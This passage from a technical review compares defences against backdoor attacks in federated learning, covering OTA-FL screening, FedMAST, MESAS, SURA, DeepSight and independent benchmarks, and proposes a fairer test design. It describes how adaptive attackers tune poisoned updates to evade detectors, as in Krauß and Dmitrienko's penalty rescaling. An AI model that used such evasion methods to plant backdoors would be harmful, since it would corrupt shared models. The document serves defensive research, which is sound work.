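*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines all layers instead of choosing some. It studies over-the-air federated learning, in which clients transmit simultaneously on the same radio channel, so their signals add up and the server receives only the total. This saves bandwidth but hides the individual updates, so under the scheme, only doubtful clients send theirs separately.

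The first stage relies on numbers that each client computes about its own update. For images, there are three:

- the cosine between the update and the global model;
- the update's length relative to the global model's;
- the share of the update's squared length that falls on its largest 1% of entries.

The server rescales each number to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum. Ma and colleagues chose the weights by simulating complete training runs under representative attacks. The server then accepts the top 50% of clients, rejects the bottom 20%, and asks the remaining 30% for their full updates.

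In the second stage, it describes each layer of these updates with nine numbers: the counts of positive, negative and zero entries, how skewed the values are, how heavy their tails are, the layer's length as a vector, its distance from the other suspects, and its distance and angle from the average of the accepted clients. At each layer, the server splits the suspects into two clusters and passes the cluster that looks more like the accepted clients, taking past behaviour into account. To be accepted, a suspect must pass at 60% or more of the layers.

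This rule's weakness is the opposite of FedSurrogate's. If an attacker poisons only the three critical layers of a ten-layer network, the attacker can pass because the other 70% of the layers are unpoisoned. Ma and colleagues did not test such an attack. Splitting every layer into two clusters also fails some clients even when all the suspects are honest.

They tested what happens when the server uses fewer measurements. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 6 of 20 clients malicious, where chance is about 10%.

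| First stage / second stage | Scaling within a limit | Constrained Euclidean distance | Constrained cosine | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three numbers / every layer | 10.9% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Cosine only / every layer | 11.2% | 10.8% | 62.8% | 16.1% |
| Length only / every layer | 90.3% | 77.4% | 46.4% | 10.9% |
| Concentration only / every layer | 10.8% | 9.7% | 10.9% | 54.0% |
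| All three numbers / whole update | 11.6% | 10.3% | 11.6% | 62.1% |

Combining the features works against every attack, although each feature fails against at least one when used alone. Inspecting individual layers makes a difference only against Neurotoxin, which hides its changes in rarely used weights.

The scheme assumes that malicious clients truthfully report their three numbers through a trusted interface. Ma and colleagues give no false positive rates, but the fixed 20% quota makes the server reject four of 20 clients in every round, even when nobody attacks.

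### Putting features on one scale

Features measured in different units need a common scale before a server can combine them. Huang and colleagues use whitening, which also accounts for features that normally rise and fall together. For each of their three measurements (the Manhattan length, the Euclidean length and the cosine), the server adds up the absolute differences between one client and all the others. This gives three totals $x'$ per client, and the client's score is

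$$\delta = \sqrt{x'^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x'}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the totals over the round's clients.

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as two measures of update length might. A client that is 2 above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, because the second feature adds little information. A client that is 2 above average on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of 8.9, because the two features rarely differ this much.

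Whitening needs more clients than features, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. With ten clients per round, whitening can handle three features but not 22.

The method did poorly in a harder test in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which used CIFAR-100 with very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1) and 4 malicious clients out of 20. With the method, the attack success rate averaged 94.5% over six attacks, compared with 99.3% for plain averaging, and main-task accuracy fell from 53.3% to 33.4%.

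### MESAS and attackers with several goals

An attacker can also constrain several features at once. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, point out that earlier tests of constrain-and-scale attacks made it hard for the attacker to satisfy several constraints together. In their example, the main training loss is 10 and two penalties are 1 and 0.0001. Training hardly reacts to the second penalty, so the feature it constrains stays abnormal. The same imbalance probably weakened the penalty in the first adaptive test of FreqFed.

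Their attacker rescales every penalty to the size of the largest loss, here by factors of 10 and 100,000. The attacker can also replace chosen parameters with honestly trained ones. All nine existing defences they tested failed against such attackers.

Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence, MESAS, passes each update through six metrics in turn. The metrics affect one another, so an attacker who pulls one into the honest range should push another out of it. MESAS uses statistical tests instead of fixed thresholds, which helps the server recognise rounds without an attack. The evaluation also includes clients whose data differ both in which classes they contain and in how many examples of each. MESAS detected the adaptive attackers consistently across nine backdoors and three datasets, and took 24 seconds on average.

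### FedMAST's 28 features

FedMAST, from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), uses the largest set of features, 22 of which describe the structure of an update.

| Family | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 4 | The update's length, its distance from the round's mean and from past accepted updates, and its cosine with the mean |
| Direction | 4 | Agreement with the other clients and with past updates, including the signs of output-layer changes |
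| Location of the change | 5 | Lengths of the output layer and the last block, and the output layer's share of the whole |
| Shape of the change | 5 | Whether a few patterns or a few extreme weights dominate a layer |
| Agreement between layers | 4 | Cosines within single layers, how evenly the change covers the classes, and the largest change in the last block relative to its length |

The server scales each feature by its median and its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median:

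$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose five clients send updates of lengths 8, 9, 10, 11 and 40. The median is 10 and the MAD is 1, so the last client has $z = 20.2$. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give it a score of only 1.8, because its own length inflates both.

From these values the server computes three scores. The first averages the two largest deviations in each family and keeps the highest average. The second similarly scores four chosen pairs of features, such as the cosine with the mean and the spread of patterns in the output layer, combining each pair as $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the two features are coherent. But the formula doesn't account for how the features normally vary together, so unlike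 whitening it gives (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score. The third compares the client with past accepted updates. The server normally rejects a client that exceeds the limit on at least two of the three scores.

The other six features measure how concentrated the changes are in three middle and late blocks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values give their strengths. For each block, the server records the strongest pattern's share and how evenly the strengths are spread. It combines these measurements into one signed number per client, which is positive when the change is more evenly spread than usual. It then keeps a running average of this number over the rounds the client takes part in, which catches an attacker who drifts slightly in the same direction every time.

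The running average made the difference against layer-wise gradient alignment, an attack in which every layer of the malicious update points in the honest direction. The three main scores each flagged less than 2% of these updates, and the running average flagged 89%. Subramanian and colleagues tried several variants on CIFAR-10:

| Variant | Attack success rate | Malicious clients rejected | Honest clients rejected |
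|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedMAST | 1.2% | 99.7% | 23.0% |
| Six concentration features removed | 24.1% | 29.6% | 25.0% |
| Six features added to the other 22 | 25.9% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Six features used one round at a time, without sign | 22.7% | 34.6% | 28.5% |
| No history | 5.7% | 67.5% | 18.2% |

Adding the six features to the general pool was no better than dropping them. They helped only when the server tracked them separately over time.

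The pattern reversed against 3DFed, where the main scores flagged every malicious update and the running average flagged none. Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack to evade FedMAST's structural features. FedMAST still rejected every malicious update, but they did not let the attacker optimise against the running averages.

### What history requires

A running average is useful only if the server can recognize the same client across rounds. FedMAST requires stable pseudonymous identifiers, and Ma and colleagues' reputation scores and FedSurrogate's averaged alignment scores also depend on recognizing returning clients. An attacker who can rejoin under a new identity starts with a clean record. Subramanian and colleagues leave this attack for future work.

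FedMAST also needs time to build a history, because it does not use a client's running average until the client's fifth appearance. That takes about 50 rounds when the server samples 10 of 100 clients. In most tests, the server started with 50 rounds of attack-free history. When it started with no history and the attack began in round 1, the server accepted the malicious updates in the two warm-up rounds, and the attack success rate was about 20%. The server rejected every later malicious update.

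FedMAST repeatedly rejects the same honest clients. Its false positive rate was between 4.2% and 23.8% across six attacks, and between 24.4% and 29.4% when the data were more uneven. Across the six attacks, five groups of client data accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections but only 6.5% of honest appearances. The server rejected these clients 69% of the time. Main-task accuracy barely changed, but the model learned little from them. The limit on the running average adds to the problem. It is set at the 85th percentile, with a floor of 0.5, so up to 15% of eligible clients can exceed it even when nobody attacks.

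### Testing models on clean data

If the server has some clean examples, it can compare the outputs of the clients' models instead of the changes in their weights. DeepSight compares outputs on random inputs, but real images can be more informative.

*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) introduced DifFense, which starts from about 20 validation images. The server alters the images step by step to split the clients' predictions into two groups as far apart as possible, then looks for outliers. This requires only the models' outputs, so it could work with encrypted weights. In tests with one to three malicious clients among 50, it detected all of them and wrongly rejected about 4–9% of honest clients.

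*EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses federated self-supervised learning, in which clients train on unlabelled images. The models turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers describing it, which a separate classifier later uses. A backdoor gives triggered images the embedding of the target class. Qian and colleagues found that this also makes malicious models' embeddings of ordinary images unusually similar, so malicious models lie in the middle of the honest ones instead of outside them.

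For each inspection image, the server adds up the cosine similarities between each client's embedding and those of the other clients. A client gains a point if its total is at least the higher of the mean and median over all clients, and loses a point otherwise. The server rejects clients with a positive final score. The images need no labels, and ten were enough on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 20% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 96.9% to 17.7%, compared with 13.0% for a clean model, while seven other defences left it above 99%.

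Because EmInspector compares clients only with each other, it always finds some that are too similar. The share of honest clients it rejected fell from 35% with no malicious clients to 20% when 10% of clients were malicious, 5% when 20% were, and zero when 40% were. It therefore makes these errors most often when there is no attack, which is what a server should expect most of the time.

Kim, Cai and colleagues propose SURA, a detector that trains each client's model for 12 steps to do worse on ten labelled clean images. The server then rejects clients whose loss rises unusually far compared with the others. The 12 steps also disturb the running statistics that many image models store to normalise their inputs, so the server restores the global model's statistics before it measures the loss. Under matched conditions, this restoration cut the attack success rate from 29.0% to 0.8%.

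On CIFAR-100, SURA rejected 95.2% of malicious clients and 1.65% of honest ones, and the attack success rate averaged 0.5%. With MASA, an earlier method of the same kind, the attack success rate was 0.35% when it used 500 images but 80% when it used ten. SURA worked less well with the same threshold on CIFAR-10 and a different network, where the attack success rate averaged 26.1%, though MASA with 500 images did worse, at 48.7%.

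The clean data is hard to obtain and must also stay secret. When Kim and colleagues gave attackers SURA's exact ten images and let them adjust both the direction and the length of their updates, the attack success rate reached 94.9%, compared with 0.4% for the same attackers without the images. Having clean data also does not guarantee protection, since *FLTrust* with 500 images still had an average attack success rate of 92.8% in these tests.

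### Whether more features make evasion harder

The case for combining features is that an attacker who suppresses one signal has to leave another. Tests by Ma and colleagues, and the opposite results for gradient alignment and 3DFed, support this for attacks that target one or a few features.

Adding features does not always make a backdoor much harder to hide, however. FedMAST's 28 features place at most a few dozen constraints on a model that had about 270,000 weights in the tests, so an attacker can still change the model in many ways without affecting those features. A feature blocks the attack only if the backdoor cannot work without changing that feature. Features can also be nearly redundant, like the two lengths used by Huang and colleagues.

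Each extra feature also raises the chance of flagging an honest client. If a server tests 22 independent features and each wrongly flags 1% of honest clients, about 20% of honest clients will fail at least one test. To bring the total back to 1%, the server must raise the limit on each feature from 2.6 to 3.5 standard deviations, which makes it more likely to miss an attacker who stands out in only one feature. Requiring two scores to agree, as FedMAST does, reduces false alarms but has the same drawback.

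How a detector sets its threshold can matter as much as which features it uses. DifFense tested three versions of the MAD rule on the same measurements. One rejected 23.2% of honest clients, another missed every attacker, and the third caught every attacker while rejecting 6.7% of honest clients.

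## Which representation exposes which attack

Published comparisons nearly always compare complete defences, so it is hard to tell how much the representation contributed. The closest to a controlled comparison is a test by Rieger and colleagues, who ran DeepSight's measurements separately in the same 20 attack settings and recorded the share of malicious clients that each one detected.

### DeepSight's measurements, one at a time

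Eighteen of the settings used network traffic from three household devices (a weather station, a smart plug and a camera), and two used word prediction. Every attack was a backdoor. The settings differed in the share of poisoned data, the share of poisoned clients, the attackers' learning rate and several other choices. For three of the measurements, HDBSCAN clustered the clients and the server rejected the outliers. A fourth version rejected clients by their Threshold Exceedings alone, without clustering.

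| Measurement | Settings in which it caught every malicious client | Lowest share caught | Where it missed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUPs, clustered | 20 of 20 | 100% | Nowhere |
| Directions of output-layer bias changes, clustered | 18 of 20 | 0% | 10% poisoned data, on the plug (0% caught) and the camera (16.7%) |
| DDifs, clustered | 11 of 20 | 0% | Word prediction, a very low learning rate, attackers imitating honest DDifs, and four other traffic settings |
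| Threshold Exceedings, not clustered | 14 of 20 | 36.7% | 10% poisoned data on all three devices, 50% on two of them, and three backdoors at once |

The DDifs caught every attacker in the two settings where the bias directions missed some, and the bias directions caught every attacker in the nine settings where the DDifs missed some. This supports DeepSight's merging of several clusterings, which caught every attacker in all 20 settings. But clustering on the NEUPs alone did just as well, so the test doesn't justify adding the other two.

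When each client's list of NEUPs was reduced to a count of Threshold Exceedings, between a third and two thirds of the attackers went undetected in six settings. Counting and clustering are also different decision rules, so part of the loss may come from the rule rather than the representation.

The test covers only measurements from the output layer or the model's predictions, and Rieger and colleagues did not run the same clustering on whole updates. The attackers also had more chances to fool some measurements than others. When they penalised unusual DDifs during training, DDif clustering caught none of them in one setting and 20% in another. Attackers did not penalise their own NEUPs in the same way in any of the 20 settings.

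### False alarms behind a perfect score

A detector can catch every attacker by rejecting every client, so its false positive rate matters too. The 20-setting test includes no false positive rates, so we don't know how many honest clients each clustering rejected. The word-prediction settings suggest that the number could be high. The malicious models there closely resembled each other while the honest ones differed widely, and Rieger and colleagues explain that DDif clustering mistook the attackers for the majority and the honest clients for outliers. If so, it accepted the attackers and rejected most of the honest clients.

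Their figures for complete defences are enough to reconstruct both error rates. In the test on IoT traffic, 32.7% of the clients that FoolsGold removed were malicious, and 84.4% of those it kept were honest. With 25 malicious clients among 100, FoolsGold must have removed 55 clients, 18 of them malicious, and kept 45, 7 of them malicious. The same calculation works for the other defences.

| Defence | Malicious clients rejected | Honest clients rejected | Attack success rate |
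|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 24 of 25 | 75 of 75 | 100% |
| Auror | 0 of 25 | 16 of 75 | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 18 of 25 | 37 of 75 | 100% |
| *FLAME* (under its earlier name, FLGuard) | 25 of 25 | 17 of 75 | 0% |
| DeepSight | 25 of 25 | 0 of 75 | 0% |

Krum has a true positive rate of 96% in this table, yet the one client it selected was malicious.

BackdoorIndicator is a defence that plants harmless marker tasks in the global model and checks how the clients' models perform on them. Dao and colleagues report that it caught at least 99% of malicious clients under three of five attacks on CIFAR-10, but also flagged 99.1% of honest clients in rounds without any attackers.

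### Backdoors and untargeted attacks in FreqFed's comparison

Fereidooni and colleagues compared FreqFed with nine other defences. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for six of them. In the backdoor test, 25% of clients were malicious and used the constrain-and-scale attack. In the two untargeted tests, 49% were malicious. They gave their training examples random labels in one test, and in the other they ran an optimised attack, which raises the model's error as far as possible while keeping the malicious models within a set distance of honest ones.

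| Defence | What it compares | Backdoor: attack success rate | Backdoor: main-task accuracy | Random labels: accuracy | Optimised attack: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | – | – | 86.6% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| None | – | 100% | 56.0% | 35.8% | 10.0% |
| Krum | Distances between whole updates | 100% | 23.9% | 45.4% | 44.7% |
| AFA | Each model's direction against the average | 0% | 80.0% | 52.3% | 60.8% |
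| BayBFed | A probability measure over the weights | 0% | 86.3% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| FoolsGold | Output-layer directions | 0% | 77.6% | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| *FLAME* | Directions over all weights | 0% | 85.6% | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSight | Output-layer energies, biases and predictions | 0% | 83.9% | 63.7% | 54.8% |
| FreqFed | Low-frequency coefficients | 0% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 77.1% |

Five rival defences stopped the backdoor completely while keeping accuracy above 77%. They use very different representations, so this attack was too easy to stop for the results to rank them. Like FreqFed, *FLAME*, DeepSight and FoolsGold cut the attack success rate to 0% on all three datasets (CIFAR-10, word prediction and IoT traffic), and *FLAME*'s accuracy was never more than one point below that of a model trained without attackers. Fereidooni and colleagues nevertheless conclude that FreqFed is the only defence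 that works on all three.

The untargeted attacks separate the defences much more clearly. FreqFed almost matched the accuracy of training without attackers, and FLAME came second. DeepSight scored lower than FLAME under the optimised attack, but not consistently, since it did slightly better on handwritten digits (70.9% against 69.3%) and handwritten characters (56.7% against 54.1%). FreqFed scored 98.3% and 81.3% on those datasets.

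DeepSight is designed to detect clients whose training data covers few labels, but an untargeted attacker doesn't need such data. In these experiments, 37% of an honest client's examples came from one favoured class and 7% from each of the others. A malicious client that assigns labels at random ends up with about 10% of each, a more varied mix than an honest client's. Its Threshold Exceedings should therefore be at least as high as an honest client's, which gives no basis for rejecting a cluster of malicious clients, since DeepSight can accept several clusters.

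Clipping isn't enough when 49% of clients are malicious, because their updates make up almost half of the average even at ordinary length. The attackers also don't need to teach the model anything specific, since any direction that harms it will work.

FreqFed's advantage over *FLAME* may come mostly from having no minimum cluster size and have little to do with frequencies. *FLAME* needs a cluster of more than half the clients, so with 49 malicious clients among 100, a purely honest cluster must include all 51 honest clients. If one of them looks like an outlier, no purely honest cluster is large enough. FreqFed could still choose the other 50 honest clients over the 49 malicious ones.

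### FoolsGold on IoT traffic

Rieger and colleagues found that a backdoor in IoT traffic succeeded 100% of the time against FoolsGold, while Fereidooni and colleagues found that it never succeeded. Phillip Rieger and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi co-wrote both papers, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the difference. Both teams used constrain-and-scale with 25% malicious clients, gave each client 2,000 to 3,000 samples of traffic, and trained the same type of recurrent network, but other parts of their set-ups differed.

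| | Rieger and colleagues | Fereidooni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data | Four merged datasets, with a weather station as the main example | 24 devices |
| Model size | About 300,000 weights | About 507,000 weights |
| Accuracy without an attack | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 100.0% | 85.4% |
| FoolsGold, attack success rate | 100% | 0% |
| FoolsGold, main-task accuracy | 99.2% | 95.7% |
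| Clipping plus random noise, attack success rate | 14.8% | 86.6% |

Rieger and colleagues attribute the failure to FoolsGold's assumption that honest clients differ from one another. A household device has few functions, so its traffic looks much the same in every home. The reconstructed counts fit this explanation, since FoolsGold removed almost half of the honest clients. It also kept seven attackers, and without clipping, these were enough to plant the backdoor.

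The attackers in the second paper may have trained harder on the backdoor, which would explain both the 0% and the much worse result for clipping plus noise in the last row of the table. Their updates would then resemble each other more, which helps FoolsGold, and would survive clipping better. The large drop in undefended accuracy also suggests a more forceful attack. This is a guess, though, and a difference in how the two teams implemented FoolsGold could produce the same pattern.

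FoolsGold did even worse when Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch with no attackers. It reached 10.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. This may be due to unsuitable settings as much as to the method itself.

### Independent benchmarks

The tests by Dao and colleagues are harder than those in the original papers. Only one or two of the ten clients in a typical CIFAR-10 round are attackers, and the attack lasts 300 rounds. Each attacker also has its own data, whereas many earlier studies gave all the attackers the same dataset. Shared data tends to make malicious updates point the same way, which should make them easier for a detector to group.

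The table gives reported results for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The shares of honest clients are estimates based on the reported precision and recall, assuming that these were pooled over all rounds with at least one malicious client. RFLBAT reduces the dimension of updates with PCA before clustering them.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, malicious rejected | CIFAR-10, honest rejected | Characters, malicious rejected | Characters, honest rejected |
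|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83.0% | 3% | 26.3% | 9% |
| *FLAME* | 11.5% | 47% | 69.4% | 52% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 25% | 93.7% | 8% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 18% | 23.5% | 12% |

The best detector on one dataset does badly on the other. Distances between whole updates work well on CIFAR-10 but badly on handwritten characters, and the reverse is true of DeepSight. Multi-Krum, which uses these distances, had an advantage because the server knew how many attackers took part in each round and rejected exactly that many clients. A real server would have to guess the number of attackers.

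*FLAME*'s scores change the most between papers. It cut the attack success rate to 0% in every backdoor test by Rieger and colleagues and by Fereidooni and colleagues, but in the CIFAR-10 test by Dao and colleagues, the rate was 84.2% with *FLAME* and 58.2% with no defence. A defence can help the attacker by rejecting too many honest clients. About 15% of the clients in those rounds were malicious, but attackers made up about 23% of the clients *FLAME* kept. Even in rounds with no attackers, it rejected 39.3% of clients. With ten clients per round and varied data, the honest ones may not form a majority cluster. Dao and colleagues also warn that *FLAME*'s clustering is sensitive to its settings and that their own code may contain errors.

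Faulty code is common enough to affect any comparison. Dao and colleagues found that most published attacks add the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker can only alter the original image. The official A3FL code also allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this.

A near-zero attack success rate is not evidence that a defence works if the attack also fails without it. Dao and colleagues also tested distributed (split) triggers on handwritten characters. The attack success rate was 0.2% without any defence, so Krum's 0.1% does not show that it helped. They attribute the weak attack to random sampling, because the attackers holding different pieces of the trigger rarely take part in the same round. When the researchers made all the attackers take part together, as the original study of this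 attack did, the backdoor became stronger and lasted longer.

The other large benchmark, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of data variety, for a total of 2,040 settings. All clients take part in every round. On handwritten digits, the most damaging untargeted attacks were subtle, such as shifting each weight by a limited number of standard deviations from the honest average. On CIFAR-10, two of the three most damaging were the crudest, random noise and sign flipping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that Krum and the median usually withstand crude attacks, but Auror does not.

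The two benchmarks also rank the defences differently. FLAME had a lower attack success rate than DeepSight in the digit tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, DeepSight did better than FLAME against four of the five attacks, and both failed completely against the fifth. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measure only accuracy and attack success rate, so we cannot tell from their results whether a defence found the attackers or limited the damage in some other way.

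### Attacks set against representations

The next table summarises the experiments. Each row's main source is in the first column, and results from other sources are cited in their cells. "Untested" means that Rieger and colleagues, Fereidooni and colleagues, and Dao and colleagues did not run that pairing separately and no other result covers it. Better defences have lower attack success rates, higher accuracy and a higher share of attackers caught.

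| Attack, measure and main source | No defence | Whole-update distance (Krum) | Whole-update direction (*FLAME*) | Last layer (FoolsGold) | Energy per output neuron (DeepSight) | Low frequencies (FreqFed) | Several features or chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled updates in one round: attack success rate, Dao and colleagues | 99.4% | 75.8% | Untested | 100% | Untested | Untested | 0.6%, Huang and colleagues |
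| Random updates, 49% malicious: accuracy, Fereidooni and colleagues | 31.2% | Usually stopped, Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Only as decoys, Rieger and colleagues | 77.0% | Untested |
| Label flipping, one class to another: attack success rate, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer | 29.6% | 51.5% (Multi-Krum) | 0.2–87% of the attacked class still recognised, *GShield* | 16.6% (FL-Defender) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
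| Optimised untargeted attack, 49% malicious: accuracy, Fereidooni and colleagues | 10.0% | 44.7% | 68.7% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 77.1% | 85.0% with 20% malicious, Xu and colleagues |
| Strong backdoor, constrain-and-scale: attack success rate, Fereidooni and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | At least 98.8% of attackers caught, Abacha and colleagues |
| Fixed-trigger backdoor over 300 rounds: attack success rate, Dao and colleagues | 58.2% | 5.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 68.2% | 70.9% over 14 attacks, Dai and colleagues | 1.7%, Xu and colleagues |
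| Diluted backdoor, 10% poisoned data on three devices: attackers caught, Rieger and colleagues | – | Untested | Untested | 100%, 0% and 16.7% (bias directions) | 100% on all three (NEUP clustering) | Attack success rate 0%, Fereidooni and colleagues | Untested |
| Distributed trigger: attack success rate, Dao and colleagues | 37.8% | 1.8% | 49.6% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 0.4%, Fereidooni and colleagues | Untested |
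| Many near-identical attackers, 10–49% malicious: attack success rate, Fereidooni and colleagues | 60.6–100% | Untested | Untested | Stopped 990 sybils against 10 honest clients, Fung and colleagues | Untested | 0% | Untested |

Numbers are comparable only within a row, and only if they come from the same source. Almost a third of the cells that pair an attack with a representation are empty, mostly in the rows for random updates, label flipping, scaling, dilution and near-identical attackers.

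FoolsGold ignores the length of updates and does not clip them, so the scaled attack succeeded every time. Krum did well against most backdoors in the long tests, where the few attackers in each round sent separate updates. It did badly against the scaled attack on CIFAR-10, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the malicious updates lying far from the honest ones but close to each other. On handwritten characters, Krum held the same attack to 0.6%.

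The low-frequency column looks the strongest, but all its near-perfect results come from the team that designed FreqFed. Its one independent result, 70.9%, is poor. The last column has a similar bias, because each of its results comes from the team that designed the defence.

In a table of representations against attacks, every entry for optimised triggers would be a failure. With an IBA trigger, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% against all six detectors that Dao and colleagues tested, including Multi-Krum, even though it rejected 81.8% of the malicious updates. Because the attacker needs to change the model so little, the few malicious updates that get past the filter can be enough for the attack to succeed.

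### What a fair test would need

A fair test would change only the representation. The experimenter would train a federation without any defence, save every client's update in every round, and then run each detector on the saved updates. If the detectors ran during training instead, they would admit different clients, which would lead to different global models. After a few rounds, the detectors would be tested on different updates.

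Every representation would then go through the same distance measure, clustering algorithm and rule for choosing which cluster to trust. The test also needs two controls, the whole update and, for each shortened version, the same number of randomly selected weights. If the 5,130 weights in ResNet18's last layer separate attackers no better than 5,130 weights drawn at random, the choice of layer contributes nothing.

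Clustering only accepts or rejects each client, which makes it hard to compare a strict detector with a lenient one. A score, such as the distance from the centre of the trusted cluster, would let the experimenter set the same false positive rate for every representation. For example, each representation's threshold could be set to flag 5% of honest clients in rounds without attackers, which would make the true positive rates directly comparable. The false positives should also be broken down by type of client, because the server could reject a group with rare data almost every time and still average 5%.

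The number of malicious updates in a test also limits how low a miss rate it can establish. The percentages in DeepSight's 20-setting test suggest that most traffic settings had 30 malicious clients. At 95% confidence, a detector that catches all 30 could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, and half that rate was enough for the backdoor to persist in FedGrad's tests. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of attackers would take about 300 malicious updates with no misses, and more if attackers in the same round behave alike.

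Each representation should also be tested against an attacker who knows which numbers the server compares and trains the poisoned model to look honest on them. The training penalty for looking different from honest clients must be large enough to influence the model, and the adapted backdoor must work when there is no defence. In FreqFed's high-frequency test on CIFAR-10, the adapted backdoor failed even without a defence, and in another of its adaptive tests the penalty may have been too small to influence training. The most useful result would be how much attack success rate the attacker loses by moving into the honest range. If an attacker can match honest clients on a representation while losing almost none of its success rate, a perfect score against uninformed attackers means little.

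The last stage would put each detector back into live training, with identical clipping for all and one run with clipping alone. Without that run, the effect of clipping can be mistaken for the detector's, as in DeepSight's CIFAR-10 test. The runs should last several hundred rounds with attackers present throughout, because detection can weaken once the global model starts learning the backdoor, as FreqFed's did in the tests by Dai and colleagues.
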